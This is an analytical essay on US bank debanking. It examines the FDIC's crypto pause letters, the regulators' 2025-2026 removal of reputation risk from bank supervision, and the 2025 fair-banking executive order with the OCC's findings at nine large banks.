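Ledger Insights found one exception among the 25 letters, about a New York bank that wanted to provide a deposit account for a stablecoin. The FDIC's *Bank's Crypto Plans Suspended* (2023), a letter dated 18 May, was probably sent to the same bank. The FDIC told the bank not to proceed with any crypto activity, including an account for a stablecoin issuer's reserves, until regulators had decided that it could do so safely. The FDIC therefore caused the bank to refuse service to a customer.

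The FDIC had specific grounds for doubting this bank. Examiners who reviewed its earlier plan to let customers trade crypto-assets found unfinished controls and incomplete documents, and previous examinations had already called for better risk management. But the examiners visited in July 2022, and the FDIC sent the findings ten months later, long after the bank had suspended the plan.

In February 2025 the FDIC (2025) released a larger set of 175 records, 111 of them about institutions that had not received pause letters. They show that a bank could face a heavy burden over a customer even when the FDIC had not prohibited the business. When a bank considered opening accounts for a crypto exchange in August 2022, the FDIC (2022) asked, among many other things, who at the bank would resolve customers' disputes and how the bank would monitor the exchange's advertisements. A small bank might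 reasonably turn away a new customer rather than answer so many questions.

The FDIC's *Bank's Crypto Account Closures* (2023) concerns a bank that told the agency about its accounts for a crypto group on 26 May 2023. Eleven days later, the bank reported that its board had decided to close them all. In July the FDIC still asked for account statements, ownership records, risk assessments and board minutes, and wanted earlier notice next time. In the same letter, it reminded the bank that regulators neither prohibited nor discouraged serving any class of customer. Nothing in the letter indicates that the FDIC had asked for the closure, and the board had authorised up to three other crypto relationships. Still, receiving these requests after closing the accounts would probably make a banker more hesitant to take on other crypto customers.

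There is also some evidence that FDIC staff told bankers they wanted closer checks on crypto customers and were not asking banks to drop them. Two memos from early 2022 record this, according to FinReg Foundry's *Document Directory*, an index of the released records. However, the index's summaries are AI-generated, and human experts have reviewed only some of them.

### The joint statements of early 2023

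On 3 January 2023 the OCC, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve published a joint statement on crypto risks. They said that if a bank issued crypto-assets on a public or decentralised network, or held them as its own property, this was "highly likely to be inconsistent with safe and sound banking practices". They also had "significant safety and soundness concerns" about banks whose business was concentrated in crypto. But they said banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any class of customer, as permitted by law. In February they issued another statement, which warned that crypto companies or their customers might suddenly withdraw deposits and advised banks on managing that risk.

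Critics regard the assurance about customers as a façade. It can be reconciled with the warnings, because a regulator can object to a bank owning Bitcoin without objecting to it holding a Bitcoin company's payroll. The passage on concentration is harder to reconcile with the assurance, because a bank can become concentrated in crypto merely by accepting many crypto companies' deposits. The agencies gave no figure for how much concentration was too much. Jonathan Gould, then a partner at the law firm Jones Day, told a House subcommittee in March 2023 that banks rarely disregard guidance even though it is not binding, and that examiners may read general warnings about an industry as an outright prohibition.

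Under the second Trump administration, the agencies withdrew both statements in March and April 2025 and stopped requiring or requesting advance notice.

### The inspector general's criticism

The FDIC Office of Inspector General's evaluation *FDIC Strategies Related to Crypto-Asset Risks* (October 2023) is mainly about the FDIC's failure to finish the reviews it had started. The agency had promised banks feedback "in a timely manner", but it set no deadline for reviewing their answers and never defined what would end a review. When one bank asked for approval of its plans, the FDIC replied that its process did not provide for a non-objection, but asked the bank not to proceed until it received feedback.

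By August 2023, some banks that had received pause letters still had no supervisory feedback on their plans, although the FDIC had stayed in contact with them. The published evaluation does not give the number of these banks or the total number of letters, because the FDIC's senior managers asked for redactions.

The evaluators also found that the FDIC had identified crypto risks without estimating how likely or serious they were. A working group had been responsible for that assessment since May 2022. This weakens the agency's defence, because it was holding up products on safety grounds without having assessed the risks. However, a regulator facing a new technology may have to act before it can measure the danger.

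The evaluators warned that the uncertainty might make the FDIC look unsupportive of crypto and "inadvertently limit" innovation. The word "inadvertently" is weak evidence about intent, because they reviewed the agency's strategy and did not investigate its officials' motives. The FDIC accepted both recommendations and added feedback timeframes to its internal procedures in February 2024.

### How House Republicans counted thirty cases

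Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee went much further in a late 2025 report, calling the regulators' conduct a coordinated attack that led to the debanking of "at least 30 entities and individuals". The only source they cite for the number is a November 2024 episode of Joe Rogan's podcast with Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in crypto companies. They do not explain how anyone checked the cases or ruled out other reasons for the closures. Their definition of debanking also includes a bank's own subjective judgement that a customer is risky, so it doesn't require any official involvement.

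The main text names five cases. Anchorage Digital, which holds crypto-assets for institutions, learned in June 2023 that its bank would close its account in thirty days because the bank was uncomfortable with Anchorage's clients' transactions. The company later laid off a fifth of its staff. MARA, a crypto company, had banked with Signature Bank before Signature failed in March 2023. It deposited $70 million at a new bank, which told it six days later to leave. MARA's chief executive, Fred Thiel, described this as "a policy decision by the bank". Thiel also testified that the buyer of Signature's accounts could not take over those of crypto companies. If the FDIC imposed that condition when it sold Signature's business, the agency cut off those customers directly, but the committee's staff do not establish who imposed it.

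The other three are crypto executives who lost personal accounts. The staff cite social media posts by two of them and a news report of the third's remarks. One of the posts, by Hayden Adams of Uniswap, dates from January 2022, before the first pause letter. These claims may all be true, and the closures clearly hurt people, but none of the five cases includes a message from a supervisor asking a bank to close an account.

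Better evidence of a wider problem comes from a survey of investment funds that Austin Campbell, an adjunct professor at New York University, described to the committee. About two thirds of the crypto funds had trouble getting banking services, compared with almost none of the traditional ones. The difference is too large to dismiss as bad luck, but it could reflect official pressure, the banks' own fears or both.

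The Republican staff's strongest evidence of the regulators' intentions is internal correspondence. By May 2022, a few months after Martin Gruenberg replaced Jelena McWilliams as head of the FDIC, FDIC staff had told the OCC that they were "standing down on many of the interagency crypto workstreams". In other messages, officials discussed limiting individual banks' activities through conditions on charters, enforcement actions "and other means", and preferred to avoid new rules unless absolutely necessary. This suggests that regulators deliberately chose case-by-case control over public rules. But the report cites these messages only as documents on file with Republican staff, so outsiders cannot read the quotations in context.

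### The regulators' defence

Crypto-assets carried real risks. Their total market value fell from $3 trillion in November 2021 to $1.2 trillion in April 2023. One crypto company that went bankrupt in 2022 had told customers for more than a year that the FDIC insured their money, and the FDIC sent public warnings to eleven other firms over similar claims. The exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Silvergate, a bank that specialised in crypto deposits, announced its liquidation in March 2023 after heavy withdrawals. Days later, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank caused the stablecoin USDC to fall below its one-dollar value.

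Less than two weeks after that, on 21 March 2023, the New York bank notified the FDIC that it planned to hold stablecoin reserves. Almost any supervisor would have hesitated. The fears in the FDIC's April 2022 letter, including runs and confused consumers, had proved well founded.

This defence is limited because the first pause letters came before the failures, which may justify the FDIC's caution in hindsight but cannot have prompted it. The failures are also a weak reason to stop banks from letting customers buy Bitcoin through an app when the bank itself never owns any, although customers could still be misled about deposit insurance. Adrienne Harris, then New York's financial regulator, also disputed that crypto brought down Signature, testifying that crypto customers' withdrawals were in proportion to their share of deposits.

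Grewal (2025), in testimony to the House committee, objected that regulators had assumed from the start that crypto was inherently problematic. Democrats on the committee invited Lee Reiners of Duke University and Shayna Olesiuk of Better Markets, a group that advocates stricter financial regulation, as witnesses for its two hearings. The Republican report names both but leaves out their arguments, so it is a poor guide to how contested its conclusions were.

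### Which kind of case was it?

The pause letters best fit the case of an agency that has the power and a legitimate aim but breaks its own policy. Supervisors may ask whether a bank can run a new business safely, and most of the FDIC's questions were about that. But the FDIC promised timely feedback and then left banks waiting indefinitely. For a bank with a partner and a launch date, an indefinite pause was close to a ban, and the FDIC imposed it without having to show that the product was unsafe.

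The regulators' stated reasons may have been a pretext, but this is unproven. In the payday lending cases, FDIC officials wrote that they despised the industry and that their legal position was weak. Neither the inspector general's evaluators nor the House staff quote anything comparable about crypto. The clearest sign of a hidden policy is the FDIC's decision to withdraw from the interagency work in 2022, when banks were asking for rules. Gruenberg had publicly called crypto a priority that February and promised "robust guidance". If FDIC officials explained the change to each other in writing, those messages would be better evidence of motive than another count of closed accounts.

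## What was reputation risk, and what changed when US regulators removed it?

Reputation risk is the risk that the public will think worse of a bank. For about thirty years, US supervisors told examiners to assess it alongside risks such as bad loans and cash shortages. The FDIC also cited it when pressing banks to stop processing payments for payday lenders. The agencies stopped using it in 2025, and in 2026 the OCC and the FDIC made that change binding on themselves. An examiner who dislikes a bank's lawful customer can therefore no longer cite the easiest reason to object, but could still use other reasons as a pretext.

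### How reputation became a category of risk

The worry that bad publicity can hurt a bank is older than the supervisory concept of reputation risk. The Federal Reserve's proposed rule *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk or Other Supervisory Tools* (2026) cites Julie Hill's law review article *Regulating Bank Reputation Risk* (2019) on this point and dates the concept's spread to the 1990s.

Regulators were then reorganising examinations around kinds of risk. In 1995 the OCC launched a programme called "supervision by risk", with nine categories: credit, interest rate, liquidity, price, foreign exchange, transaction, compliance, strategic and reputation risk (OCC and FDIC final rule, Federal Register, 2026). The OCC later renamed transaction risk "operational risk" and dropped foreign exchange as a separate category, but it kept reputation risk.

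In November 1995, Federal Reserve guidance listed reputation among six kinds of risk. It defined reputation risk as the chance that bad publicity about how a bank does business, "whether true or not", would drive away customers, reduce revenue or lead to expensive litigation. The phrase made sense because a false rumour can start a run as easily as a true one, but it also allowed an examiner to cite reputation risk without finding that the bank or its customer had done anything wrong.

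Reputation risk then became part of everyday supervision. The FDIC added it to manuals and guidance, and its supervisors cited it in formal and informal enforcement actions. OCC examiners rated banks on reputation in the agency's Risk Assessment System, which is separate from the CAMELS ratings.

Over the past ten years, about 17 per cent of the OCC's matters requiring attention (MRAs) listed reputation as a concern. It was the primary concern in only about 1 per cent, and most MRAs that listed it also listed other risks. The share listing reputation rose from under 3 per cent in 2016 to about 25 per cent in 2017, and the OCC does not explain why. The increase seems more likely to reflect a change in record-keeping than a change in examiners' concerns. If so, the low 2016 figure does not reliably show how often examiners raised reputation in the Choke Point years.

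The Federal Reserve searched ten years of its written criticisms and found the word "reputation" in 4.6 per cent of those sent to bank and savings and loan holding companies, and 1.5 per cent of those sent to state member banks. Its description of the method doesn't quite match these figures, because it says staff calculated the share of examinations with such a criticism in each year and then added the yearly shares together. If so, the typical yearly figure would be much lower. Neither agency counted examiners' spoken remarks.

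### How the agencies removed it

The OCC announced on 20 March 2025 that it would stop examining banks for reputation risk, and the FDIC stopped at about the same time. The Federal Reserve followed on 23 June. These announcements changed what examiners did but not the law. The OCC points out that its March bulletin was not legally binding, so a later head of the agency could have withdrawn it just as quickly.

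A regulation is harder to undo, because an agency must normally propose the change, take public comments and give its reasons. The OCC and the FDIC published a proposal on 30 October 2025, after an executive order in August called for an end to politicised debanking. They issued the final rule on 7 April 2026, and it took effect on 9 June.

On 2 June the agencies also reissued 15 joint guidance documents without the term "reputation risk", on subjects from subprime lending to cybersecurity, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators reissue 15 guidance documents removing 'reputation risk'* (2026). They presented this as a complement to their earlier steps in their joint announcement, the OCC's *Agencies Remove Additional References to Reputation Risk* (2026). In August the OCC and the FDIC finalised standards that direct examiners towards material financial risks, as Sanneh reported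 in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* (2026).

The Federal Reserve's rule is still only a proposal. The Board voted 7–0 in February 2026 to propose it, and Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, called reputation risk a "vague and inherently subjective standard" in her *Statement on Reputation Risk Proposal* (Bowman, 2026). Michael Barr voted for the proposal, although he opposed all three of the Board's proposals on capital requirements the following month, so the idea had some support beyond the committed deregulators. Comments were due by 27 April, according to the law firm Winthrop, which predicted in *OCC and FDIC codify the prohibition on the use of reputation risk* that the final version would resemble the other agencies' rule. The Federal Reserve's list of Board votes showed no final rule as of 25 November (Federal Reserve, 2026). Until the Board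 adopts one, the banks it supervises are relying on a policy that it could reverse without consulting anyone.

Congress could settle the matter for all the agencies by statute. The Financial Integrity and Regulation Management (FIRM) Act, which Senator Tim Scott introduced in March 2025, would remove reputation risk from federal bank supervision, but it does not appear to have become law. On 1 December 2026 Jonathan Gould, who now heads the OCC, was still asking Congress to address reputation risk in supervision, according to EconoTimes' *Gould Asks Congress to Consider Three Changes to U.S. Bank Oversight*.

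### What examiners may no longer do

Under the final rule, OCC and FDIC staff may not criticise a bank, "formally or informally", or take adverse action against it on the basis of reputation risk. They also may not require, instruct or encourage a bank to refuse a customer, drop one or change the terms of service on that basis. Because the rule bars encouragement, it also covers moral suasion.

The rule defines reputation risk as any risk, "regardless of how the risk is labeled", that a bank's conduct could harm the public's view of it for reasons "not clearly and directly related" to its financial or operational condition. An examiner therefore can't avoid the rule by relabeling the same concern. The agencies added "operational" after the proposal because customers may also flee a bank that they expect to break down after a cyberattack. One commenter feared that the addition would let examiners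 consider reputation again under another name.

The OCC's *Prohibition on Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), a summary addressed mainly to bank executives, omits the rule's adverbs and describes the banned concern as one "unrelated to" the bank's condition. Suppose a bank serves an unpopular company and might lose a few depositors over some years because of it. That concern has some relation to the bank's finances, so an examiner could raise it under the summary's wording. Under the rule's own text, which is what binds the agency, the relation is probably too indirect for the examiner to raise it.

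"Adverse action" covers nearly everything a supervisor can do to a bank. It includes giving any negative feedback, contributing to a lower rating, refusing an application, adding a condition to an approval and raising a capital requirement. The agencies say in their explanation of the rule that it also includes oral feedback and remarks that an employee calls informal or preliminary, or that senior staff never approved. The prohibition would therefore apply even if field staff had acted against policy, which was the FDIC's defence in earlier cases.

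Examiners could still hint that they disapprove of a bank's customers. When a commenter asked whether examiners could have "constructive conversations" with banks about strategy and customer relationships, the agencies confirmed that they did not mean to hinder such talks. An examiner who asks why a bank would want fireworks businesses as customers might be criticising the bank or discussing its strategy. The bank's managers would have to guess which, and they would be as worried about their rating as before.

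A separate provision bars the agencies' staff from pushing a bank to drop a customer because of the customer's political, social, cultural or religious views or constitutionally protected speech. It also bars them from doing so "solely" because the customer is in a politically disfavoured but lawful business that they think presents reputation risk. Some commenters wanted "solely" removed because it seemed to let examiners count reputation as one reason among several. The agencies kept it so that supervisors could still object to a disfavoured business that also posed another risk, such as credit risk. The loophole looks smaller than the critics feared, because the general ban on encouraging a bank to drop a customer on the basis of reputation risk does not contain the word. However, an examiner who has both a permissible and an impermissible reason can still record only the permissible one.

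The rule restricts the agencies and, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026), imposes no obligations on banks. A bank may still close an account because its own directors dislike the publicity. Commenters asked the agencies to make banks give customers written reasons for closures, or report the number of closures each year, but the agencies replied that this was outside the rule's scope. The rule therefore gives customers who lose an account no new way to find out whether an examiner was involved.

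### Proving intent

The rule also forbids any supervisory action "designed to" punish or discourage lawful political or religious activity, protected speech, or a lawful business that anyone at the agency dislikes for political reasons. The proposal had referred only to the dislikes of "the supervisor", and the agencies widened it to cover bias in the head of an agency as well as in an examiner. The wider wording would cover the situation the FDIC's auditors described, in which regional officials acted on what they believed their leaders wanted.

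One commenter suggested banning actions that had the effect of discouraging a lawful business, whatever the intent. The agencies refused, because sound criticism of a bank's loans can have that effect by accident. Intent therefore has to be proved, and the agencies say they will look at both the effect of an action and the reasons given for it. Poorly supported reasons or unexplained differences in the treatment of similar parties may be evidence of a hidden motive. Cutting a group off from banking altogether may also be evidence, because financial and compliance risks are unlikely to be high enough to justify this for every member.

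These are sensible tests, but an outsider can hardly apply them without the confidential examination records, so the agency would usually be judging its own staff. The agencies point the public to two complaint websites, but these are for complaints about banks, and a customer who never learns of an examiner's remark can't report it.

An examiner with a hidden motive would most likely cite money laundering, since examiners can question almost any customer relationship on those grounds. The agencies acknowledge this danger and say, in their explanation of the rule, that it prohibits using money-laundering concerns as a pretext for reputation risk. But the text of the rule provides that nothing in it restricts their authority to enforce the main anti-money-laundering provisions. A bank could argue that the phrase "regardless of how the risk is labeled" also covers pretexts, but the agency could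 cite that explicit exception in reply.

The Federal Reserve's proposal is less detailed. It would bar the Board from using reputation risk in examinations and from encouraging banks to refuse customers over protected beliefs or disfavoured lawful businesses. But it has no list of adverse actions and no test of intent. It also keeps the 1995 definition, without the exception for a bank's financial condition. Read literally, that definition would count publicity about a bank's weak finances as reputation risk. The Board says examiners can deal with such dangers under liquidity risk or another existing category. This is probably true, but the other agencies' definition avoids the problem.

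### Does a bad reputation predict failure?

The OCC tested whether it would lose useful warnings by dropping reputation risk as a category. It built statistical models of past bank failures, using the banks' reputation ratings, their CAMELS grades and data from their financial reports. Once the models accounted for CAMELS grades, the reputation ratings did not help predict failure, but separate ratings of basic financial risks still did. MRAs that mentioned reputation did not predict failure either.

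This is a good argument against keeping a separate reputation rating, but weaker evidence that reputation does not matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 banks have a poor reputation rating. Half of those 100 also have weak CAMELS grades, as do 50 of the other 900. One in ten of the weakly graded banks fails, and none of the rest do. Five of the 100 banks with poor reputations therefore fail, against five of the other 900, which makes banks with poor reputations nine times as likely to fail. Yet 10 per cent of weakly graded banks fail whatever their reputation rating, so the rating adds nothing to the prediction once a bank's CAMELS grade is known.

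That result could arise because weak banks merely attract bad publicity, or because examiners noticed damaging publicity and marked down the bank's management for it. In the second case, the old CAMELS grades already reflected the publicity. The rule now forbids any downgrade based even partly on reputation risk, so future grades will leave that information out, and a test on the old grades can't show how well the new ones will work.

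A warning may also look useless because it led the bank to fix the problem and survive. This can explain only part of the result, because the same is true of warnings about credit or liquidity, and the OCC found that its ratings of financial risks did predict failure. Failures are also rare, which makes a modest effect hard to detect, and the agencies do not report how many they studied. A scandal can also cost a bank a lot of money without making it fail, as when Wells Fargo paid billions of dollars in penalties after its employees opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The OCC accepts that no statistical analysis could remove these concerns completely.

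The OCC also tried to measure how subjective its supervision had been. It ran examiners' texts through a common language-processing program that scores them from 0 (least subjective) to 1 (most subjective). MRAs that mentioned reputation averaged 0.43, and the others averaged 0.33. The program scores only wording, so the results can show that examiners used more opinionated language about reputation, but not that their judgements were wrong or biased.

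Evidence of harm to customers is also limited. The OCC cites a 2025 study by Sachdeva and colleagues, which found that regulators' reputation concerns at a few banks may have reduced lending to controversial firms, but that those firms found similar credit at other banks. The OCC reasons that having to search for credit was still a burden, and that the damage could have been greater if regulators had pressed more banks. The FDIC had no data on how many of its banks had come under such pressure and thought the rule's total economic effect was "unlikely to be substantive". The case for the rule therefore depends more on how easily officials could misuse a standard they could not explain than on proven harm.

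### The objections

Opponents of the rule pointed to the bank failures of spring 2023, when depositors lost confidence and withdrew their money. The agencies answered that depositors had lost confidence in the banks' finances, which the rule still allows examiners to criticise. But this answer depends on how reputation risk is defined. Publicity that brings down a bank nearly always does so by draining its deposits or income, and supervisors can then class it as a liquidity or earnings problem. The agencies say they have never seen reputation risk be the main cause of a bank's unsafe condition, partly because they classify such cases under these other headings.

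Others feared that examiners would lose an early warning of misconduct, because complaints and bad press may reach them before there is enough evidence to prove fraud, discrimination or predatory lending. The agencies replied that all of these remain illegal and that examiners will keep checking for them, with more time to do so. This reply addresses the concern where the law is clear, but it is less convincing for new practices that harm customers and that no rule yet forbids. Arguably, though, banning such practices is a job for Congress or a public rulemaking.

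Several commenters wanted the agencies to keep reputation risk but set clearer standards for measuring it. The agencies said that nobody had proposed a workable measure and that they knew of none. They added that even a better measure would not be worth the effort without a clear link to financial harm. Written criteria would have helped banks by letting them challenge an examiner who departed from them. But after thirty years the agencies still could not tell banks how to measure reputation risk, and it is hard to see why another attempt would have gone better.

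### A coal lender and a company with fraud complaints

Suppose a bank with $50 million in capital has lent $120 million to coal mines in one valley. An examiner tells the bank to reduce this exposure, and it stops lending to mines. The rule allows the examiner's instruction because the danger is that the borrowers will default. The agencies give the example of a bank with too many loans in one sector, and say that examiners can properly criticize this concentration even if doing so discourages further lending to that sector.

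The examiner may also expect public hostility to coal to lead to laws that close mines. A prediction that coal will become unpopular can still be about repayment, because the definition of reputation risk concerns the public's view of the bank. The examiner breaks the rule by adding that customers might dislike a bank that finances coal.

An examiner who simply disapproves of coal could leave out that last remark and write only about default. To detect the motive, someone would have to compare the bank with one that has the same capital and has lent the same amount to a different industry with comparable risk, such as cattle ranching. If the ranchers' bank received no criticism, the difference would need explaining. It would be even more suspicious if the examiner had told the first bank to stop lending to mines altogether when reducing the total to a safe level would have dealt with the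 risk.

Now suppose the customer is an online subscription company with 900 complaints of unauthorised charges. The agencies say public concern about fraud falls outside their definition of reputation risk, because fraud directly affects a bank's finances and operations. An examiner may therefore ask what the bank knows about the complaints and how many payments the company's customers have reversed. The number of complaints means little without the number of customers, since 900 is 0.03 per cent of 3 million but 15 per cent of 6,000.

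If the bank investigates and finds that the customers did authorise the charges, the only remaining objection is that the company looks bad, and the examiner is not allowed to press it. The FDIC's Chicago case was similar. After examiners found the bank's controls reasonable, a field supervisor objected to the payday lender's reputation instead. The 2026 rule would still allow the examiners' visit but would prohibit the supervisor's objection. To get the same result today, a supervisor would have to say that the controls were inadequate, and the evidence against that claim would be in the examiners' confidential report.

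## Did the 2025 fair-banking order end political pressure on banks or redirect it?

On 7 August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told regulators to stop examining banks for reputation risk, and to find and punish banks that had turned customers away for political reasons. The order took one tool away from supervisors but gave them a new one by having them police banks' choice of customers. The administration calls this fair access to banking, but banks may now feel pressure to keep the customers it favours.

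### What the order requires

Under the White House's *Executive Order 14331* (2025), a bank commits "politicized or unlawful debanking" if it restricts services or worsens terms for a current or prospective customer because of their political or religious beliefs, or because of a lawful business that the bank "disagrees with or disfavors for political reasons". Banks must instead judge each customer individually and by objective risks. A blanket refusal to finance coal mines would probably fail that standard.

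A bank can meet this definition without breaking any law, despite the word "unlawful" in the label. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders from discriminating by religion, but it does not mention politics, and it covers only credit. A bank that refuses a loan because of the borrower's party may therefore not have violated any federal statute.

The order's penalty rules reflect this gap. The order gave regulators 120 days to identify banks with any past or current policy, formal or informal, that encouraged politicised debanking. But they may fine a bank or impose a consent decree (a binding settlement) only if the conduct violated existing law. Besides the credit act, the order names two statutes against unfair or deceptive practices, which might apply to a bank that promised neutrality and didn't practise it. Regulators also had 180 days to search their complaint data for cases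 of religious discrimination to refer to the attorney general. The order gives customers no right to sue.

The Small Business Administration (SBA), which guarantees loans that private lenders make to small firms, received harsher instructions. It had to require its lenders to make "reasonable efforts" to find and reinstate customers they had debanked, and to invite back applicants they had refused, but only where the lender broke the SBA's own rules or the law behind its main loan programme. According to *OCC releases findings on large bank debanking activities* (2025), from the community bank trade group ICBA, the SBA told lenders in August 2025 to stop debanking and report on their compliance, and in October it gave community banks a simpler form. A lender that complies has to decide for itself which old refusals were political and then tell the people concerned, who might use the notice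 against it in court, so many lenders would presumably prefer to find no such refusals.

In the order's preamble, the President accuses regulators of using Operation Choke Point to push banks away from lawful industries. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) also describes the order as a way to keep regulators from promoting such policies. Yet the order's fines and referrals apply to banks. For regulators, it requires new manuals and a Treasury strategy, but no inquiry into which officials applied the pressure.

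### The levers that need no broken law

The OCC's other tools depend less on proof of a violation. OBA's *OCC issues information on 'debanking'* (2025), from a state bankers' association, summarises two bulletins the OCC issued in September 2025. In one, the OCC reminded banks that they must protect customers' financial records even when a government agency asks for them. This restrains officials of any party and responds to the order's complaint that the government had encouraged banks to flag payments containing words such as "MAGA".

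The other bulletin made debanking a factor in the OCC's decisions about banks. *OCC Bulletins Signal Heightened Scrutiny of Debanking Practices* (Today's General Counsel, 2025) reports that the OCC will consider a bank's past record and current policies on debanking when the bank applies for a charter, a new branch, a merger or the power to manage trusts. It will also consider debanking when rating banks under the Community Reinvestment Act, a 1977 law meant to make banks serve the places where they take deposits, including poorer neighbourhoods. A bad rating can hold up a merger. The law fits this purpose loosely, since a bank's refusal to finance a national gun manufacturer has little to do with lending in any one neighbourhood.

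These levers give banks a reason to keep accounts, through the same calculation that once led them to close accounts. Suppose a bank loses $50,000 a year on an online seller of gun accessories because many buyers dispute their payments (the figures are invented). The bank also wants approval for a merger worth $200 million to its shareholders. If closing the account would raise the chance of a refusal by more than one in 4,000, the bank does better to keep the seller for the year, even if no official ever mentions the account.

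The bank would make the same calculation for an abortion-rights group with equally costly payments, but its managers might judge the risk to be lower if they doubted that this administration would take up the group's complaint. A neutrally worded bulletin can still have an uneven effect if bankers expect uneven enforcement. The effect would also be strongest on banks that want to expand, because a bank with no application pending has less to lose.

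The 2026 rule on reputation risk would probably not help the bank much here, because it was aimed mainly at officials who want an account closed rather than kept open.

### What the OCC found at nine banks

The OCC reviewed the nine largest national banks it supervises: JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citibank, Wells Fargo, U.S. Bank, Capital One, PNC, TD and BMO. In preliminary findings of 10 December 2025, the OCC (2025) concluded that all nine had made "inappropriate distinctions" among customers because of their lawful businesses. The evidence was thin at that stage. Banking Dive noted that the OCC described no dealings with a named customer and drew on the banks' environmental and social policy statements from 2020 to 2022. The restricted businesses included firearms, private prisons, tobacco and pornography, according to American Banker's *OCC says banks limited ties to controversial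 sectors*. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC issues preliminary findings on its supervisory review of large banks* (2025) adds political parties and committees. Some banks refused such customers, and others put them through extra review.

The ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the American Bankers Association, noted that the OCC's findings did not address the part that the OCC and other agencies may have played in pressing banks to avoid industries such as crypto. Yet nine days earlier, on 1 December, Jonathan Gould, the head of the OCC, had said in the agency's *Comptroller Issues Statement on Congressional Debanking Report* (2025) that the previous administration's actions had "discouraged and prevented" banks from engaging with digital assets. The OCC's findings listed digital assets among the sectors that the nine banks had restricted. If Gould was right, the banks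 imposed some of those restrictions because of pressure from supervisors.

The law firm Winston & Strawn warned in *OCC releases preliminary findings from debanking investigation* that regulators could now treat as unlawful debanking what banks had once considered a proper response to reputation risk. That complaint is fair for the years before 2025, when OCC examiners still rated banks on their reputations, but it does not excuse a banker who refused a customer out of personal dislike.

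The full report followed on 14 October 2026 and covers January 2020 to September 2025. OCC staff reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and received about 50,000 documents from the banks, totaling about 420,000 pages, according to the agency's announcement, *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). These figures show how large the review was, not how many people lost accounts.

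The documents included internal messages, which can show motive in a way that a published policy can't. The case against PNC is the clearest of those in *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026). In 2021 PNC declined a line of credit to a media company after employees raised concerns about its conservative owners. One employee wrote that the owners' public views were "very contrary to PNC's beliefs/values". JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused commercial services to a conservative retailer between 2021 and 2023, and employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from internal records. The removal suggests that someone thought the references would look bad, but it doesn't show how much the retailer's politics had influenced the refusals.

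Capital One turned away customers on both political sides: organisations that supported abortion rights, a gun-rights organisation, and a public education group whose political arm had endorsed Democrats. In *OCC says nine largest US banks engaged in debanking practices*, Mullick (2026) describes another case, in which a bank-owned payment processor closed the account of a merchant selling pro-Trump goods.

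The TD Bank case is much weaker. Staff raised concerns about the views of an anti-immigration nonprofit that had applied for a federal pandemic relief loan, but the group withdrew its application because it did not qualify, so it would not have received the loan regardless of those concerns.

Bank of America's case differs from the others because the bank tried to win back a customer, a private prison company, after Trump returned to office. The reputational risks of serving the company had barely changed. The bank may have dropped the company under political pressure and then felt free to return, or it may equally have been trying to please a new administration that needed detention space. Under either explanation, the bank changed which customers it wanted in response to politics, which the order was supposed to stop.

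Gould called the report "irrefutable evidence" that the largest banks had discriminated against customers, but the announcement's main finding was only that all nine banks had policies that "may have led" to refusals or limits. Brown reports that the OCC acknowledged it could not determine how common debanking was or what it had cost customers, and that it did not establish in every case that politics had caused the refusal. Complaints are a poor basis for such estimates because many customers never learn why a bank refused them. The PNC messages are good evidence about one decision at one bank, but the report does not show whether there were dozens of such decisions or many thousands.

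The order's reach also depends on what counts as a political reason. Gould presented the findings at a press conference in Lexington, Kentucky, with Congressman Andy Barr and representatives of the local coal and firearms industries. According to the OCC's account of the event, *OCC Comptroller Gould* (2026), he said that banks had restricted coal because they feared headlines and protests. A banker who expects protesters to drive away depositors may have no opinion about coal. The order covers a business that the bank itself disfavours "for political reasons", and it is unclear whether giving in to other people's politics qualifies. If it doesn't, many of the sector policies fall outside the definition.

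### The consumer bureau and the President's lawsuit

Mullick, citing Reuters, notes that the OCC's report brought no immediate fines. That is unsurprising if the clearest cases concern politics, because the credit discrimination law does not cover it. Gould said that the banks' own reforms might not be enough and that the OCC would consider further changes to its rules and supervision of the largest banks.

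Other agencies have joined the campaign, which now extends beyond banks to payment companies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which enforces one of the statutes on unfair and deceptive practices that the order names, began acting against the nine banks within a day of the OCC report. Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026) calls this one of the bureau's few moves under this administration. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had already sent warning letters about debanking to the heads of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard in March 2026, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's overview *The debanking minefield*.

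In January 2026 President Trump himself sued JPMorgan Chase and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, alleging that the bank had closed his accounts for political reasons. JPMorgan still denied this in October 2026, and Brown mentioned no ruling in an account of the dispute that month.

A lawsuit is in one respect a better way to pursue such a grievance than private pressure from an examiner, because the bank can answer it in front of a judge. But this plaintiff appoints the head of the OCC, which supervises JPMorgan and decides on its applications. The bank therefore has to consider what its supervisor might do if the bank wins, as well as what the court might award if it loses. That could make a settlement attractive even if the claim were weak, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the bank had settled because of the claim or because of concern about its supervisor.

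### Enforcing fair access or favouring friends

The administration's best legal argument rests on the OCC's governing statute, in which Congress charged the agency with assuring "fair access to financial services" as well as safety and soundness. Gould can therefore reasonably call fair access a "mandate", but the statute does not define fair access. The OCC tried to define it in a rule during the last weeks of Trump's first term, and the Biden administration put the rule on hold, according to Covington's *Executive order raises temperature on debanking issues* (2025). The 2025 order reaches more institutions than that rule did.

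Other points favour the administration. The order protects all political beliefs, and the OCC published cases in which the victims were liberal groups. Gould said in Lexington that the agency was "not forcing these banks to serve every customer". The President also stated his preference in a signed public document that anyone can read and object to, whereas FDIC officials in the payday lending cases acted on an unwritten understanding of what their leaders disliked.

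However, the order has left supervisors with wide discretion and changed what they use it for. The President declared in its first section that banks had engaged in political debanking, then asked regulators to find the banks that had done it. The sectors in the OCC's announcement, which include coal, oil, firearms, detention facilities and digital assets, are mostly ones this administration has championed. That may simply reflect which industries banks avoided in those years. But a manager at one of the nine banks could tell from the announcement alone which customers would be politically dangerous to drop.

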